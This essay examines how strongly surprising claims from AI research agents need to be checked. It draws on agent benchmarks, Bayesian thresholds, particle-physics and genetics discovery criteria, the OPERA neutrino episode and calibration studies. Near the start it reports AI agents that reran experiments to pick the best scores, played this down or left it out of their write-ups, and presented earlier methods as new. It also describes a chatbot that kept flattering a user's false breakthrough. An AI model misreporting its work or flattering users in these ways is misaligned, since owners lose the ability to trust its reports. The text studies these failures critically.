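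GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training, and part of its score came from repeated runs. Epoch AI corrected for both and put the figure at 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The agents' own write-ups made the work look better than it was. When the models couldn't make progress, both reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Some of the reported gain therefore wasn't real. If random variation between runs has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above its true level on average. Both write-ups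 also described the new mechanisms at length and barely acknowledged the work they were based on, so they presented some old ideas as new.

Two newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, also scored lower than SDPO. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of SDPO. Its write-up presented the method without mentioning SDPO, although the model had searched the starting code for that name. Someone who read only the write-up could have mistaken a remembered idea for an independent discovery.

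These results come from a single task, and the comparison sets a high standard for the agents because Epoch AI chose SDPO for having worked. Researchers presumably tried many other methods in the same period that didn't work, and most human teams given 3,000 hours of computing would probably not have matched SDPO either. The test is better evidence about the agents' honesty than about how they compare with a typical researcher. An owner who reads only the write-up should give little weight to a claimed gain, however able the agent is.

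### When the result belongs to one program

Even an honest result may reveal less about an idea than it seems to, because testing an idea requires turning it into a program. If one of five programs based on the same idea does well, the reason may be a detail missing from the idea's description. To measure how much this matters, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, took four ideas for improving predictions from tables of data. They had a language model write several programs from a fixed description of each idea and selected the best for each idea. They then tested that program on new data, along with 12 fresh programs written from the same description.

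They did this with a tightly limited agent and a freer one that could work in a longer session. The table shows the average gain in accuracy over the starting program, in percentage points, across 18 datasets. The agents chose between ideas by averaging the results of five programs for each idea.

| What they measured | Limited agent | Freer agent |
|---|---|---|
| The selected program, on the data used to choose it | 0.72 | 1.48 |
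| The same program, on new data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh programs for the same idea, on new data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A report based on the first row would have credited the idea with four to seven times the benefit it had when someone programmed it again. The selected program was still useful, and anyone could copy its code. But showing that an idea works takes more evidence than showing that one program scores higher. Running the same code again wouldn't have revealed the difference, because between 69% and 83% of the programs that ran successfully had exactly the same accuracy in all three training runs.

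These averages are a poor guide to how much to discount other results. On a typical dataset, the selected program beat the fresh ones by only about 0.03 points, and a few datasets account for most of the average. Among programs that faithfully followed the freer agent's descriptions, removing one dataset cuts the advantage from 0.33 points to 0.01. All the programs in this part came from one family of models. Averaging several programs before choosing an idea didn't lead to clearly better choices than relying on one. The safest lesson is that an agent should write a new program from its own description of an idea before claiming that the idea works.

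### Two studies that the original authors rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions with no single score to improve. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one question per agent. One question was about controlling a language model's persona. The other was about detecting when data in a table has changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the language model and extra money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

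They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and quickly gave up on them. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When later experiments went badly, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. Both agents left more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

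The data agent also overestimated how much its own failed searches showed. It tried six statistics based on the model's internal workings, found that none gave a useful signal, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". If each attempt had a 10% chance of detecting a real signal, six failures would lower the odds that one exists only to 53% of their starting value. With small datasets, the chance of detection may have been even lower.

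The two papers failed in several ways. The data agent's general conclusion didn't follow from its evidence, and Nguyen found no positive contribution beyond what others had published. The persona agent's own reviewer said that one of its findings was close to true by definition, so even if correct it was worth little. The original authors were interested in one of the persona agent's results, which was that training a model on the style of harmful answers, without the harmful content, did not make it behave badly more generally.

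Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents didn't hide or misrepresent their experiments. They dropped attractive claims when the results contradicted them. One agent seemed to have overturned its own negative finding, but then checked the statistics and found a mistake. The different tasks may explain the difference in behavior, since Epoch AI's agents had a score to raise, but the models and instructions differed too.

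Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and had their own preferred answers. The rejections were also not very surprising, since twelve collaborators had given a median estimate beforehand of a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. If each paper independently had that chance, both would fail 49% of the time. A third run, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different setup, had nearly all the same weaknesses, so they are less likely to have come from one model or its tools.

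Across many rounds of revision, the AI reviewer built into the system never accepted a draft, and it warned the agents of many of the problems that the human experts later raised. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. It is hard to tell how good the stricter reviewer was, because this study included no strong paper to test it on. If it would have rejected a strong paper too, its rejections were not evidence that these drafts were weak.

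### Breakthroughs in conversation with a chatbot

A person working alone with a chatbot may hear only its lenient judgment of their ideas. In August 2025 The New York Times reported on a Canadian recruiter who had spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking with ChatGPT. He came to believe that they had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break widely used encryption. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. When he described the idea to Google's Gemini, it put the chance that the idea was real near zero.

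Fifty answers in one conversation are little more evidence than one, because each builds on what came before. An answer from another company's model in a new conversation is more independent. Most of the tests people have proposed for such cases rely on this independence. The user decides beforehand which answer would change their mind, then asks a model that knows nothing about the project, without revealing whose idea it is. It also helps to ask for earlier work on the idea, since chatbots too readily agree that something is new. The most demanding test is to predict the result of a measurement that would come out differently if the idea were wrong, and then make the measurement.

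Many of these theories would fail a much simpler check, because they add quantities with different units. Others may be correct and new but answer a question no researcher is asking. People can also find reasons to exempt themselves from this kind of advice. One person who read it while working on such a project felt crushed by how well it fit, but half decided it didn't apply because the AI had only helped to organize the reasoning.

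## How much checking does a surprising claim need?

A chatbot that approves nearly every idea adds almost nothing to the probability that an idea is right. To find out how much a check has to add, we can turn Bayes' rule around and start from the confidence we want:

required likelihood ratio = desired odds / prior odds

Suppose earlier searching has left a claim with a 1% chance of being right, and the agent's owner wants to be 95% sure before announcing it. The prior odds are 1 to 99 and the desired odds are 19 to 1, so the checks together need a likelihood ratio of 19 × 99, or about 1,900.

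When a reviewer who passes 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones passes a claim, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of 9. If reviewers err independently, three passes multiply the odds by 729, which raises a probability of 1% to 88%, and four multiply them by 6,561, which raises it to 98.5%. The owner therefore needs four reviewers, who will all pass a true claim only 66% of the time. A mechanical check that passes every true claim and one false claim in 10,000 can raise the probability from 1% to 99% on its own.

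| Probability before checking | Ratio needed to reach 95% | Independent reviewers needed | After one reviewer's pass | After the mechanical check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 2 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 171 | 3 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 1,881 | 4 | 8% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 18,981 | 5 | 0.9% | 91% |

After one reviewer passes the claim, the probability that it is true still ranges from 0.9% to 90%, so whether to believe it depends on how hard others have searched. After the claim passes the mechanical check, the probability ranges only from 91% to almost 100%. Search effort then matters little for judging whether the claim is true, though it still affects whether somebody already knows the result.

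Testing can rarely show that a check is this reliable. To be 95% sure that a check passes fewer than one false claim in 10,000, someone would have to test it on about 30,000 false claims and see it reject them all. People who are confident in such a low error rate usually are because they understand how the check works.

### How other fields set the bar

Particle physicists call a signal a discovery only when it reaches five sigma, or five standard deviations above what known processes would produce. Chance alone gives a result that large about once in 3.5 million tries. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces the rule to the 1960s, when physicists looked for new particles in so many places that smaller signals were bound to turn up by chance.

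Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, considers a single threshold inadequate. He suggests a higher threshold for more surprising claims and for searches with more opportunities for a chance result.

| Search | Surprise if true | Lyons's threshold | Probability of a chance result this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | None | 3 sigma | 1 in 740 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | 5 sigma | 1 in 3.5 million |
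| Supersymmetric particles | High | 7 sigma | 1 in 780 billion |
| Gravitational waves | None | 7 sigma | 1 in 780 billion |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | Over 8 sigma | Under 1 in 1,600 trillion |

Physicists expected gravitational waves to exist. Lyons still asks for seven sigma because the waves could arrive at any time and in many forms, so a search has many chances to find a false signal.

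A high sigma doesn't always favor the new theory. In one of Lyons's examples, known processes predict 10 events, a new theory predicts 100, and the experiment records 31. That is 5.3 sigma above what the known processes predict, but 31 events are about 120 million times as probable under the known processes as under the new theory. This likelihood ratio depends on both predictions, while sigma is calculated only from the known processes' prediction.

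Geneticists have set a threshold with the calculation at the start of this section. A genome scan tests a huge number of gene variants, few of which affect any given disease. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, describe how the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium chose its threshold in 2007. It assumed prior odds of 1 to 100,000 and a 50% chance of detecting a real link, and it wanted odds of 10 to 1 that a reported link was real:

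threshold = (1/100,000 × 0.5) / 10 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The consortium reported 21 links, and other studies have replicated virtually all of them. Most geneticists now use a significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* explains this as the usual 5% risk of error divided among a million independent tests. Under the consortium's assumptions, the odds are 100 to 1 that a link meeting this threshold is real.

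A stricter threshold also misses more real links. Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, simulated the effect of relaxing it from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁷. Of the extra links this produced, 18% were false in studies of about 20,000 people and 8% in studies of more than 120,000. They recommend the strict threshold when following up each link is expensive (creating an animal model, for example) and the looser one when a few false leads do little harm.

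Bayarri and colleagues also give a limit on the evidence a p-value can provide. Under fairly general conditions, the likelihood ratio is at most 1 / (−e × p × ln p). A p-value of 0.01 therefore corresponds to a likelihood ratio of at most about 8, which is weaker evidence than one pass from the reviewer above. Raising a claim's probability from 1% to 95% would take a p-value of about 0.00002.

Companies that test changes to their websites have an unusually good source of priors. In an A/B test, a company shows the old version to some visitors and the new one to others, chosen at random. Large companies have run thousands of these tests, so they know roughly how many ideas work. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, use this record to calculate the false-positive risk, which is the probability that a statistically significant improvement isn't real:

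risk = α(1 − s) / [α(1 − s) + power × s]

Here *s* is the share of ideas that work and α is the chance that a useless idea produces a statistically significant improvement, usually 2.5%. With 80% power, the risk of a false positive is 5.9% at Microsoft, where about a third of ideas work, and 26.4% for Airbnb's search, where 8% do. If a second test of the same kind also succeeds, Airbnb's risk falls to about 1.1%.

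Kohavi and colleagues also apply Twyman's law, which holds that a figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. Their example is a web page design that seemed to raise the share of visitors who took the desired action by 337%, with a p-value of 0.009. Twelve of 75 visitors took that action with the new design, compared with three of 82 with the old one. Kohavi and colleagues had never seen a gain near that large in tens of thousands of tests. They put the false-positive risk at 63%, even if a third of ideas work, because a test this small had only a 3% chance of detecting a more realistic gain of 10%. The test could have detected a true gain of 337%, so their argument depends on how rare such gains are.

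### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

All of these thresholds guard against chance, but faulty equipment can produce a result that passes them easily. In September 2011, the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent 730 km through the Earth's crust, from CERN near Geneva to a laboratory under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, arrived 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than light would have (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*). The random error was 6.9 nanoseconds. The team estimated the systematic error, which comes from things like clocks and cables and doesn't shrink with more data, at 7.4 nanoseconds. The combined error was √(6.9² + 7.4²), or 10.1 nanoseconds, so the result was 6.0 sigma from the speed of light.

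The claim had a very low prior probability because physicists had tested Einstein's theory of relativity many times without finding a deviation. Neutrinos from a star that exploded in 1987 had matched the speed of light to within two parts in a billion. OPERA claimed a difference of 25 parts in a million, although its neutrinos had much higher energies.

Suppose the claim's prior probability was one in a million. Chance produces a 6-sigma result about once in a billion tries, so if chance were the only possible source of error, such a result would raise the probability to 99.9%. But if one careful experiment in 1,000 has an undetected fault that causes an error this large, the likelihood ratio is at most about 1,000, and the claim has only a 0.1% chance of being right. Measuring more neutrinos would not improve this, because the fault would affect them all.

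Lyons describes a useful test from the physicist Bob Cousins, which is to ask how much larger the systematic error would have to be to bring a result down to the threshold. For OPERA, a systematic error of 10 nanoseconds instead of 7.4 would have reduced the result to five sigma, and an error of 19 to three. An overlooked error of that size was much more plausible than a neutrino travelling faster than light.

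The team looked for such an error for months and then repeated the measurement. As CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* (2011) describes, the new beam came in pulses only three nanoseconds long, so the team knew much more precisely when each neutrino had left. About 20 neutrinos again seemed to arrive early, which ruled out pulse length as the source of the error. If pulse length had accounted for half of the risk of error, the repeat gave a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the claim.

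The real fault was in an optical cable that both measurements used to carry the time from a satellite receiver on the surface to OPERA's clock underground. *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) notes that the cable was badly connected while the team collected all its data from 2009 to 2011, including the repeat. Too little light got through, which delayed the clock by about 73 nanoseconds, so OPERA recorded each neutrino as arriving too early.

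ICARUS, another experiment in the same laboratory, had its own timing system and detected seven neutrinos from the same short pulses, all consistent with the speed of light. Those seven were better evidence than OPERA's 16,000 because they didn't depend on the cable. After correcting for the cable and for a second fault that had partly hidden the first, Adam and colleagues revised the early arrival to 6.5 nanoseconds, with a random error of 7.4, which is consistent with no difference.

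### When a model checks its own work

A model rereading its own argument is much like OPERA repeating its measurement with the same cable. Suppose half of the model's false claims come from slips, which it catches 90% of the time when it rereads them. The other half come from a misunderstanding it still has, so it passes 90% of them, the same rate as for true claims. The model then passes half of its false claims, so passing one rereading has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. Further rereadings can't raise the combined ratio above 2, so a claim that starts with a 1% chance of being right stays below 2% however many times the model approves it.

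Testing the model on errors that other people planted could greatly overstate how well it catches its own. It might catch 90% of the planted errors because it doesn't share the misunderstandings behind them, but its own false claims are harder for it to catch because it has already accepted them once. About two-thirds of the answers to Erdős problems that Aletheia's verifier passed were flawed, so the problem can be large.

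Rereading is still worth a few cents, since in this example it removes half of the false claims and only a tenth of the true ones. The owner can learn more by giving the checker something the first run lacked. A model from another company may not make the same mistake, especially if it works on the question without seeing the first answer. Running code is better, because the result doesn't depend on any model's judgment.

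### What automatic checks leave open

The proof checker Lean tests every step of a proof with a small core program. A bug in that program could still cause Lean to accept a false proof, so the maintainers of Lean's library ran the Riemann proof through several independent checkers.

A more common danger is that the formal statement differs from the one people care about. In Lean, natural numbers can't be negative, so subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0 (for example, 2 − 3 = 0). The statement "if a − b = 0, then a = b" is true in ordinary arithmetic, but an agent that wrote it for Lean's natural numbers could correctly disprove it with a = 2 and b = 3.

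Even a small rate of such slips matters when the intended problem is hard. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of proving a conjecture as intended, and 2% of formal statements contain a slip that makes them easy to prove. Then only about a third of the proofs that pass Lean will settle the intended question. If an expert reads each statement and catches 95% of the slips, the share rises to 91%. The expert doesn't have to read the proof, which may be thousands of times longer than the statement.

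For software, a memory-error detector stops a program when it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Its alarm is close to proof that an error occurred, but the error may not be in the library being tested. The agent usually writes a small test program that calls the library. If this program supplies 256 bytes but tells the library to expect 300, the library will read past the end of the data, and the mistake is in the test program. A real crash may also not matter to users, as curl's maintainers decided about most of the real problems that AI scanners reported. If the detector reports no error, that result covers only the inputs the agent tried.

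Testing on held-out data, which the agent can't see while it searches, can expose results that fit the original data by luck. The test loses its value if the agent keeps trying until it passes. It also can't reveal a leak that affects both sets of data, as when the trading strategy used the next day's prices. A replication that collects new data with different equipment can catch such faults, but it is usually the most expensive check.

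### Is the result already known?

None of these checks can show that a result is new, so novelty needs a separate check. Many AI research systems have one, but it can pass an idea that somebody has already published or reject one that is new.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, measured both errors. They had a language model rewrite each of 95 recent machine-learning papers as four proposals that looked new, changing the wording, the motivation and sometimes the theoretical starting point. A good check should reject all 380. They also collected 400 AI-generated ideas that a good check should pass, because the ideas were absent from earlier papers but partly appeared in later ones. They ran seven existing checks and their own, ClaimNov, on both sets.

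The last column in the table is the share of new ideas that passed a check divided by the share of disguised papers that passed it. This is the likelihood ratio of a pass, which measures how strongly passing the check suggests that an idea is new.

| Check | Disguised papers caught, of 380 | New ideas wrongly rejected | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimNov | 367 (97%) | 1.5% | 29 |
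| CoI-Agent | 368 (97%) | 3.8% | 30 |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 362 (95%) | 39% | 13 |
| AI Scientist, first version | 380 (100%) | 52% | Probably over 60 |
| ResearchAgent | 338 (89%) | 98.5% | 0.1 |
| ARC (compares wording) | 85 (22%) | 0% | 1.3 |

Most of the older checks that caught nearly all the copies also rejected many new ideas. A pass from the first AI Scientist is strong evidence that an idea is new, but relying on it means rejecting half of the new ideas. ResearchAgent passed a larger share of the copies than of the new ideas, so its approval makes an idea less likely to be new. CoI-Agent did about as well as ClaimNov on this test but cost almost four times as much per verdict.

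ClaimNov splits a proposal into a few separate claims, looks for earlier papers that cover each one, and gives a language model all the matches to judge together. Judging them together matters because most good research builds on known results. When Liu and colleagues instead rejected any proposal with a central claim that was already known, the check caught all 380 copies but also rejected 57% of the new ideas. When they added one published contribution to each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov passed 91 of the modified ideas and CoI-Agent passed 76.

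The first AI Scientist was found to label well-known ideas as novel, yet it got a perfect score in Liu and colleagues' test because they gave every check a short list of papers that already included the original. In real use, the system has to find that paper itself, and its keyword searches often missed it. If a search finds the original only half the time, the likelihood ratio of a pass from ClaimNov falls from 29 to about 2. In the image library, where half the real flaws the agent found in the old program were already known, a pass would then raise the chance that a flaw is new from 50% to 67%, instead of 97%.

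The test covered only AI research, and the same model wrote and judged the disguises, so the rates may differ elsewhere. A literature search also can't find unpublished work, such as a private bug report.

### Auditing a whole search

An agent may report a high score after dozens of experiments when it could have reached the same score without any. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit called the Discovery Certification Protocol to detect this. The audit has three stages, and the owner must fix the rules before the agent starts.

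1. The agent's result has to beat a baseline on data that nobody has shown it.
2. Fresh agents try to match the result. They get the same model, budget, starting information and web pages, but no record of the first agent's experiments and no new measurements. If any of them succeeds, the claim that the result depended on the experiments fails.
3. An optional stage compares agents that receive true experimental results with agents that receive uninformative messages, to see whether the results helped.

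If none of *n* independent fresh agents succeeds, the upper limit on their success rate is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk of error. In two audits, on yacht and radar data, none of 96 fresh agents matched the result. With α at 1%, the upper limit on their success rate is 4.7%.

These audits were fairly easy to pass. The agents had to fill in a table of 16 values, and the original agent had ten measured values, while the fresh agents had only two and had to guess the rest. Ning and colleagues ran the audits themselves and issued no formal certificate, because that would require an independent authority. The third stage was inconclusive in both cases.

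Passing doesn't establish that a result is rare or that it is new to the world, and Ning and colleagues leave the question of newness to scholars. If fresh agents could succeed 4.7% of the time, at least one of 100 other users of the same model would almost certainly have the result already.

When an agent reports many findings at once, its owner can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems look for patterns in the behavior of other models, such as how often an image generator draws orange cats. With existing methods, the false discovery rate was often between 40% and 95%.

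Their remedy is to test each proposed pattern on new data and give it an e-value. This is the money a gambler would have after starting with $1 and betting that the pattern is real, at odds that would be fair if it weren't. Suppose the agent has tested *K* patterns and the owner will accept a false discovery rate of α. The owner can then report the *k* strongest patterns if each has an e-value of at least

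K / (α × k)

With 100 patterns and a target false discovery rate of 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of 1,000, while ten findings need 100 each. The required e-value rises in proportion to the number of patterns tested, so an agent that searches more needs stronger evidence. The procedure brought the false discovery rate down to about the 10% target but lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. A newer version recovers some of these by using the number of patterns the agent actually tested instead of a maximum set in advance.

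Even if the rate for the whole batch is 10%, the rate among reports on well-searched programs can be much higher, so each surprising finding still needs the calculation for single claims.

### Which checks should come first?

When several checks can each rule out a claim, a good way to save effort is to divide the effort each check takes by the share of claims it rejects, then run the checks from the lowest result to the highest.

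About 91 of every 100 reports on the old program in the image library are false. Suppose an automatic test costs $1 per report and rejects nearly all the false ones, while an engineer's review costs $36 per report. Testing all 100 first costs $100, plus about $324 to review the nine that remain, whereas reviewing all 100 first costs $3,600 before any tests are run.

| Check, in the usual order | Typical cost | What it can catch | What can still be wrong |
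|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the claim with known limits, such as a chip's capacity or trading costs | Minutes | Impossible or unprofitable claims | Anything within the limits |
| Search earlier work | Cents to hours | Published results | Unpublished or differently worded results |
| Run an automatic check | Cents to days of computing | Bad proofs, imaginary flaws, lucky fits | A misstated theorem, a harmless crash, leaked data |
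| Have another company's model try the question without seeing the answer | Dollars | The first model's own mistakes | Mistakes that both models make |
| Ask an expert whether the result answers the intended question | Hours | Misread questions and trivial results | Errors the expert overlooks |
| Replicate with other people, data and equipment | Weeks to years | Faults in the original data or equipment | Faults common to both studies |

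The order of the checks varies by field. Putting a long proof into Lean can take more work than an expert's first look, and for Erdős problems a thorough literature search was the hardest step. A claim that was likely from the start can do without the most demanding checks. A reported flaw in a program written last week may need only a reproduced crash, while a report of neutrinos travelling faster than light needs a second laboratory to repeat the timing. Anyone who can't carry out the check that a claim needs can still publish it as an unexplained result and ask others to look for the mistake, as the OPERA team did.

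## Do models make this adjustment, and how can they be trained to?

An owner who wants to check the least likely claims most thoroughly could start from the confidence the agent reports. This works only if that confidence is roughly accurate and falls when many others have searched the same place and found nothing. Studies from 2026 mostly find that reported confidence is much too high.

### How well stated confidence matches results

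In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents estimated their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. This overstates the odds by a factor of 12, as much as ignoring eleven failed searches would when detectability is unknown. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, even though the agents had less information. Agents were best calibrated when prompted to look for bugs in the work instead of judging it.

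*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on questions whose evidence was hard to find. Of the models' 167 wrong answers, 120 (72%) came with a confidence of 80 or more out of 100, and only 15 came with a confidence below 50. No model declined to answer, but the test gave no credit for declining.

Discussion among agents can make this worse. According to *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose by about 5.5 points during discussions that ended in a right answer and by about 10.5 points during those that ended in a wrong one. Groups that were wrong finished at nearly 90% confidence. That may help explain how 80 agents could endorse an OpenSSL flaw that didn't exist.

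Inflated figures can still be useful for ranking. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent's confidence helps sort likely successes from likely failures, but that nobody should read it as a probability without recalibrating it. An owner can recalibrate it by replacing a stated 77% with the 22% that past results support. The owner needs a separate record of results for each level of search effort, as with the old and new programs in the image-library example.

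### When the tool is wrong and the fit looks good

*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026), from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is the most careful of these measurements. Agents had to measure how a plate of unknown material conducts and stores heat. Each agent could design four experiments and fit a simulator to the results. It then gave a range for each property that it was 95% sure contained the true value. In some tasks the simulator left out a physical feature of the plate, such as a glued joint inside it. The simulator's best fit could then look nearly perfect and still put the conductivity 12% too low.

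When physics was missing, most models' ranges contained the truth between 20% and 62% of the time, compared with 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra and Fable achieved this by designing experiments in which the missing physics hardly mattered, for example by heating the plate gently, rather than by giving wide ranges. Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, and its ranges were about as narrow or narrower. Every model did well on the roughly 30% of tasks that had nothing wrong with them, so Astra and Fable didn't succeed by treating every task as flawed.

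Asking the models for wider ranges did not help. Explaining the strategy of gentle heating and similar measures made the ranges more accurate overall, but hardly changed how often they contained the true value. An instruction to "be humble about well-searched fields" may have just as little effect, though nobody in this study tried that.

### Do agents let evidence change their minds?

An agent that disregards its own measurements is unlikely to make good use of other people's failures. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on problems from chemistry and neighboring fields, such as working out which metal ions a solution contains. They then classified each step in a sample of the runs, 619 according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*

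The agents obtained a result but did not use it in 68% of these runs. They stated a hypothesis and never tested it in 53%, and revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. Showing an agent the first steps of a successful run helped with routine work but not with the harder chemistry. These figures may overstate the problem for current models, since the study used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b. A language model also classified the agents' behavior.

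Two other studies suggest where the difficulty lies. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents usually collected the evidence that would have identified the cause of a fault, and they reliably revised their hypotheses when shown one piece of evidence by itself. They could also find the decisive observation in a full record when told what each possible cause predicted, but they could not work out those predictions themselves. Applying Bayes' rule requires those predictions. An agent weighing failed searches would likewise have to work out how likely the searchers were to find a flaw if one existed.

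Prior knowledge can also override the data. In ten tasks about genes in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), agents got 87% of the answers right without seeing any data, but only 27% after the researchers replaced the gene names with meaningless codes. When the researchers reversed the data, agents that saw the real names followed the reversed evidence in 58% of runs, while agents that saw only codes followed it in 93%. Similarly, a model might doubt a proof of a famous conjecture because it associates the conjecture's name with failure, rather than because it has estimated how many relevant people tried to prove it.

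### DISCERN: noticing a problem and then forgetting it

In *DISCERN*, Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 203 tasks with real biological data. Some tasks contained a trap. In one of these, an analysis program runs without errors and returns results that look complete, but its default setting breaks broad regions of the genome into fragments and so underestimates their total size.

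Agents fully recognized a problem of this kind in the analysis in 425 cases, but in 126 of them (30%) they received only half credit for matching their conclusions to it. The share ranged from 19% for Claude Opus 5 to 38% for DeepSeek. So when an agent's report mentions a limitation, readers can't assume that the agent's conclusion takes it into account.

The opposite mistake was even more common. Eight of the datasets had nothing wrong with them, and the models correctly accepted them in only 19 of 64 cases. Opus 5 accepted five of the eight, and GPT-6 Astra accepted one. If the other 45 responses were all false alarms, the false alarm rate was 70%. Even if the models also flagged every corrupted dataset, their warnings would have a likelihood ratio of only 1 / 0.70, or about 1.4.

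Huang and colleagues also showed agents evidence that contradicted expectations they had just stated. Kimi K3 proposed a hypothesis in 92% of these cases, while Astra declined to in all of them. Astra often gave reasons for declining, but a model could decline every time without being able to tell strong evidence from weak. In a separate set of tasks on nuclear decay, Astra did follow the conflicting evidence, so a model's caution in one field is a poor guide to its caution in another.

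### Can models judge an idea before testing it?

To set a prior, a model needs some sense of which ideas are promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research. Researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would prefer the same proposal 77% of the time.

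The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the 92 pairs. A single model that guessed would do that well about 4% of the time, and the best of several guessing models would do so more often. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of agents. These scores measure agreement with experts, not with how the research turned out, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

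Models do much better when they can run experiments and see the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. The best expert used 2.3 times as much computing (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score. So a model that judges proposals poorly on paper may still judge well during an experiment.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) bears more directly on well-searched fields. It had six models read the literature up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared these with papers from 2026. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the models' proposals lower than the human papers, especially on expected success. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. In the experts' opinion, an idea that nobody else pursued was more often a weak direction than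 an overlooked opportunity.

### An experiment nobody in these studies ran

None of these studies varies how much others have searched while keeping the evidence for a claim fixed. An experiment on software could do this in five steps.

1. Write thousands of new functions and plant a flaw in half of them.
2. Run many different tools and models on the functions. Form four groups of functions in which the first 0, 3, 10 or 100 searches found nothing.
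3. Have an agent with a new method report flaws in each group. Select reports so that the four groups match in length, detail and quality of argument.
4. Show each report to the model under test, with a true account of the earlier searches, and ask how likely the report is to be right.
5. For each group separately, plot stated confidence against the share of reports that were right. This is a calibration curve.

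Under the assumptions used earlier for a new kind of searcher, 91%, 71%, 48% and 9% of the reports in the four groups will be right. If the groups were equal in size, a model that gave every report a 55% chance of being right would look perfectly calibrated over the whole collection. Only the separate curves for each group would show that it had ignored how thoroughly others had searched.

Getting 500 reports for the last group, functions that survived 100 searches, would take about 18,000 functions and nearly a million searches, so a first version might stop at ten searches per function. A test that takes less computation would show the model one report several times and change only the stated history. A history of ten failed searches should divide the model's odds that the report is true by about 11. But this measures only how the model reacts, since inventing a history doesn't change whether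 the report is true.

Two further conditions would show whether the model adjusts its confidence for the right reasons. In one, the hundred searchers examined a different function, so their failure should not change the model's confidence. In the other, the report includes a crash that anyone can reproduce, so the earlier searches should hardly affect the model's confidence that the flaw exists.

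### Why rewarding correct answers produces bold claims

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so the model scores best by always guessing instead of admitting doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) makes this argument and blames common benchmarks for scoring models the same way.

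They proposed telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. An agent that announced 100 possible discoveries, each 10% likely to be right, would on average earn ten points under the first scheme and lose 260 under the second.

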